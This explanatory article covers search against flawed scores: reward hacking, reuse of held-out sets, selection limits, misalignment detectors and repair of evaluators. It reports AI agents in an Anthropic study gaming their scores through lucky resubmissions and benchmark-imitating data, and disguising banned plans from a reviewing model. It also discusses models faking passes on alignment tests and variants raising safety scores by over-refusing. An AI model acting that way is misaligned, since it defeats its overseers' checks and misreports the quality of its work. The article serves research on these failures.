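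Whether gradient descent helps, or random choice among good fits is enough, depends on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that Chiang and colleagues' result survives a change of loss function but disappears with a network built to have no preference for simple functions. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein try to separate the influence of the training method from that of the design as networks grow. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies one simplified kind of network, a product of matrices. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, where gradient descent does better, but generalises better as more matrices are multiplied together.

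Generalising in this sense means doing well on new examples under the same score, so none of these results protects a builder from a bad proxy. Madhow and Wang's argument implies that if a shortcut fits the training examples as well as the intended rule does and needs a smaller network, a random draw will probably land on the shortcut. Their proof also covers wrong labels, with an error limit of about W × ε for a network W units wide when a fraction ε of the labels are wrong. For a network 1,000 units wide, the limit is therefore about 100% once one label in 1,000 is wrong, which guarantees nothing.

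### Method or amount?

The search method does affect how badly a proxy is exploited, but there is stronger evidence for the effect of the amount of optimisation, measured by how far the proxy score has risen. Gao and colleagues saw that effect with both methods they tested, over a wide range of reward models. The effect of the method is harder to generalise. Repeated updates can reach very rare exploits that a single round of selection can't. Averaging over noisy weights works against exploits that depend on precise weights, but not against broad ones such as always giving the most common answer.

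ES may well hack some rewards less than GRPO does, as Qiu and colleagues found. Establishing this would require training the same model with both methods against the same flawed reward and comparing true quality at equal proxy scores. The conciseness experiment came close to equal scores, but it used only eight questions and measured quality only by whether the answers were nonsense. Until there is a larger test, a builder who switches from GRPO to ES should expect to need the same checks on the score.

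## What narrows the gap between score and intended quality?

A developer who can't write a perfect scoring function can keep some tests out of the search and use them to check the selected variant. These tests need to be of a different kind from the ones used for selection, because new questions from the same source reward the same shortcuts. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tried this on a large scale, using AI agents to search for training methods that make small language models safer.

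### Climbing on some tests and checking on others

The study covers ten failures, including deception, leaks of private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote the code, and another model checked the code for forbidden steps. The method was then used to train a model with 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes. The agents could read one another's code and scores, so the search was hill climbing with a language model writing the mutations.

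Each score combined results from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what percentage of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these percentages with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gaps on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so it scores lower than a method that closes 20% of each gap.

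The agents never learned of the held-out benchmark, which tested the same failure in a different setting. The researchers also tried the methods on larger models and ran Petri, an automated audit. In Petri, a language model invents situations that might provoke the failure, talks to the model under test and rates that model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

The winning methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and up to 96% for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. On the held-out benchmarks, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and audit scores improved for almost every failure. The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, so the audits are a test less biased by that selection.

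Climbing on several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team climbed on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the benchmark held out for that failure. If the researchers had looked only at that held-out benchmark, they would have concluded that the method generalised. Three more teams each climbed on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winners' average change on three unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

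The check on general abilities was much weaker. It rejected a method only if knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell by a statistically significant amount, and with 200 to 300 questions per test, it could miss a fall of about 11 points. Instruction-following fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of these falls was statistically significant on its own, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all ten.

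For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference.

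A monitor read the agents' records afterwards and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten attempts built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewing model (some did more than one). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky resubmission. If a score has a random error of three points, the best of ten resubmissions will be 4.6 points too high on average, so a search should keep the average of repeated scores instead of the best. The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

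### How often can builders reuse a held-out set?

A held-out set is no longer independent of the search once builders adjust the search in response to its scores. Replacing the set after every evaluation is expensive, so statisticians have designed ways to limit what each evaluation reveals about it.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, did this for machine-learning competitions. Their leaderboard announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of five points, a contestant can see only about 20 improvements between 0 and 100%. A short record of which submissions improved, and to what score, therefore contains everything the leaderboard has revealed. For k submissions and a margin η, the record needs at most

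(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits

A record of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ forms, so the contest could have followed at most 2ᵇ paths. Blum and Hardt bound the chance of a misleading score on any one path, then multiply by the number of paths. For 1,000 submissions and a margin of five points, the record takes up to 358 bits. By their argument, about 50,000 examples are enough to keep the announced best score within ten points of the truth with 95% confidence, but a set of 200 examples gives no useful guarantee.

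These are worst-case figures, which allow for contestants who deliberately attack the leaderboard. On submissions from a real competition with little overfitting, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary method.

Hill climbing could run on such a leaderboard, since it depends only on whether a variant is better. An evolution strategy could not, because it needs every variant's score. Parallel searches are also a problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which implies that ten separate populations need about ten times as many examples as one.

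Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed Thresholdout, a method that compares a result on the training data with the same result on held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a deliberately noisy figure. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number of times it detects overfitting stays within a much smaller limit. A population-based search could reach that limit quickly, because the winner of each round usually has an inflated score. The method is therefore better suited to a builder who consults the held-out set occasionally than to a search that consults it every round.

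### Counting bits of selection

Builders can also search fewer variants. Choosing one of k random variants, as in best-of-n selection, can make a flaw at most k times as likely as in a variant picked at random. Each doubling of that likelihood is one bit of selection, so the limit is log₂ k bits, which is about 4.9 for 30 variants, 12.3 for 5,000, and 19.9 for a million.

The number of variants also limits how lucky the winner can be. If the search makes its variants without looking at the n selection questions, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy on average by no more than

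√(ln k ÷ 2n)

Adding questions is usually a better way to lower the limit than reducing the number of variants. With 200 questions, the limit is 15 percentage points for 5,000 variants and 9 points for 30, a reduction of a little over a third. Using four times as many questions halves the limit.

Bits add up over rounds, so choosing one variant in 30 for 100 rounds can apply up to 490 bits of selection. An evolution strategy can use more information per round because it uses all 30 scores. With 200 questions, each score has 201 possible values, so one update can depend on up to 230 bits. These are upper limits, and similar variants with similar scores supply far less information.

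Limiting selection to a few bits does not protect against a common flaw. In the chemistry test described earlier, if one variant in ten favours the most common answer, 3.3 bits of selection are enough for every selected variant to have that flaw. Limiting the number of candidates works best against exploits that are rare among random variants.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence on how far it is worth raising the score. They ranked all the methods for two failures by score and audited four from each ranking, with lower audit scores indicating greater safety.

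| Failure | Original model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked methods gave nearly all of the improvement, so a builder might lose little by stopping much earlier. But four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the gains stop or only slow down, and small models may have reached the limit of what 30 minutes of training can do. The winners were also no worse than the middle-ranked methods, within the error of the audits, so continuing past them did no visible harm.

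Another way to limit a search is to penalise distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, and a strong enough penalty prevented nonsense answers in the conciseness experiment. In the Anthropic study, 63% of the agents' methods included an anchor to the original model, either a KL penalty or a supply of ordinary training examples. These anchors were meant to protect general abilities and may have limited the fall in instruction-following. A penalty can't help when the flaw is already common in the original model.

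### Is choosing with a check safer than training on it?

The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that using a detector to validate models is very different from training against it. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and a random idea produces an aligned model (one with the goals its developers intended) 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights would make it pass.

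If the developer adds the test to the training loss, gradient descent will probably make that small change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails and tries another random idea, the first model to pass is aligned with probability

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

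This is consistent with the limit on selection. A model passes 18% of the time, so waiting for a pass applies 2.5 bits of selection, slightly more than the 2.3 bits needed to raise the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%.

The calculation assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, but a reader of the essay objected that they probably don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, so 20% of ideas work, and a 50% chance that it is hard and none do. A random idea still works 10% of the time. But the developer keeps trying until a model passes, and that model is aligned 69% of the time if alignment is easy and never if it is hard. The overall chance that it is aligned is therefore 35%, not 50%. If the first pass comes only on the eleventh attempt, the chance is about 19%, because ten failures make it more likely that alignment is hard.

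A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general rule. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned one passes)

Training on the test usually makes the second factor worse, but it may improve the first. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, a passing model would be aligned 60% of the time, which is better than 50%. According to the reply, this could happen if training on the test shapes a model's values early, before the model is able to fake a pass. Nobody has measured either factor for a real alignment test, so it's unclear which approach is better in practice. A builder needs to estimate both factors to decide.

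Population-based search falls between MacDermott's two cases: training on a check, and using it only to discard failures and retry. Making random variants once and taking any that pass is close to discarding and retrying. Breeding the next generation from the highest scorers is closer to training on the check, because later variants start from ones that already nearly passed. MacDermott acknowledges that ordinary validation also uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, but expects it to overfit far less than training does.

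### Selecting for several measures or for variety

An older remedy is to stop ranking every variant on one scale. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, keeps variants that behave differently from earlier ones, whatever their scores. In a maze, a search rewarded for getting closer to the exit can get stuck in the dead end nearest the exit, while one rewarded for reaching new places eventually finds the way out. Like the archives described earlier, quality-diversity methods use the score, but only to compare variants with the same kind of behaviour. Akhbari notes that AlphaEvolve organises its programs partly with MAP-Elites, the best known of these methods.

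*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a related method on a language model with seven billion weights. It evolved 32 adapters, small sets of added weights, for 50 generations. Each adapter got separate scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Selection favoured adapters on the Pareto front of these scores, especially those with the fewest close neighbours. An archive with 1,000 cells kept the best adapter found for each combination of the three scores.

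Coverage was measured as the share of 50 prompt clusters on which a method was right more than 60% of the time. Median coverage over 30 runs was 82.5% for EvoPref and 70.0% for ORPO, the best of the gradient-based methods. The share of prompts with near-identical answers fell from 20.6% to 11.0%. On a general preference benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, at 75.5% and 75.0%. EvoPref's coverage dropped to 71.2% without the archive and to 70.0% without the preference for sparse regions, so the gain in coverage depended on protecting variety.

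These results are weaker evidence about the proxy problem than they appear. EvoPref produces an archive of nearly 200 adapters and ORPO a single model, so EvoPref has more chances to cover a cluster. Llama Guard both selected adapters for harmlessness and graded their safety afterwards, so the grade can't reveal Llama Guard's own mistakes. The 100 honesty questions used for selection were also part of the final honesty test. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their scorers are imperfect and that they had no human evaluation. Their theoretical prediction of 80% coverage doesn't support the result either, because their formula yields 33% with the values they give and reaches 80% only if one of its terms is left out.

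Using several measures also gives little protection if they share a loophole. Chen and colleagues ran two larger searches that used Petri audits of ten kinds of harm as the score. A model can improve on nearly all ten by refusing more requests, so they rejected any variant that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. On a model with 32 billion weights, this rule accounted for 69 of 73 rejections. The highest-scoring rejected variant scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. The winner only just met the limit on refusals, as one should expect when a search keeps the highest scorer that a rule allows. Because Petri was used as the score, it was no longer an independent check on these models.

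Requiring novelty had mixed effects in the same study. When agents could submit only methods that a language model rated as surprising, the best sycophancy method scored higher, closing 34% of the gap instead of 23%, but behaved worse in the audit. For power seeking, the best score was unchanged and the audit result was much better. These results come from only one run per failure.

### Repairing the score while the search runs

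Builders can also fix the evaluator as they discover its faults. If it changes in the middle of a round, scores from before and after the change aren't comparable, so recent systems freeze it during each round and revise it between rounds. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) lists several systems that revise a written marking guide alongside the model it is used to score.

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents that carry out tasks such as reorganising files. A language model wrote a checking program for each of 30 tasks, along with examples of right and wrong outcomes. The programs agreed with the benchmark's verifier on all 141 examples. But when the search used them to improve an agent running on the model GLM-5.2, the programs accepted 21 distinct outcomes, of which 3 were wrong. A search tends to turn up errors that the examples don't cover.

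To repair a program, the system compared the wrongly accepted outcome with one from a stronger model and turned the difference into new examples. It kept a revised program only if the program also gave the same results as before on all the earlier examples. This removed all three errors. GLM-5.2's verified successes had already risen from 6 to 18 of the 30 tasks under the original programs, so even a flawed evaluator can guide a useful search. However, the researchers could identify the wrong outcomes only because the benchmark had a verifier, and most builders who need such a system won't have a verifier.

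*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves the evaluators as well as the agents. Within each period of the search, one frozen evaluator scores the agents while rival evaluators compete on a fixed set of examples with known answers. A rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples, and the system then deletes all scores that depended on the old one. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, adding an evolved code reviewer to the usual tests raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. The percentages reported for that test are all consistent with a total of 112 tasks, so the gain would be eight tasks.

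Their work on scientific papers deals with a biased score more directly. A reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Whenever a new reviewer replaced an old one, their search collected the AI papers the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions, though it was less accurate than the comparison reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, and the method treats every collected AI paper as one to reject. AI writers trained against these reviewers got more acceptances from a panel of AI reviewers, but no human reviewers read the papers.

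Each fix also changes what the search selects for. After Ofria randomised the test's inputs, the digital organisms evolved a different way to get past it. In the Anthropic study, the reviewing model's rules led a few agents to write descriptions that would hide what their code did.

Even a good detector can fail if the search still takes the highest scorer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 variants are sound and the other 100 have exploits that lift them above every sound one. A detector catches 90 of the 100. A builder who picks at random from the 910 that pass will get a variant with an exploit 1.1% of the time, but a builder who takes the top scorer will get one every time. If the builder trains the next detector only on the 90 caught variants, it may miss the same ten again.

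Examples with known answers reduce this risk because the agents can't influence them. But Iacob and colleagues' system reuses the same examples each time it chooses an evaluator, so the winning evaluator's score is also partly due to luck. A builder who keeps fixing the score needs a separate test that wasn't used for any of the fixes, and has to replace that test once it has guided one.
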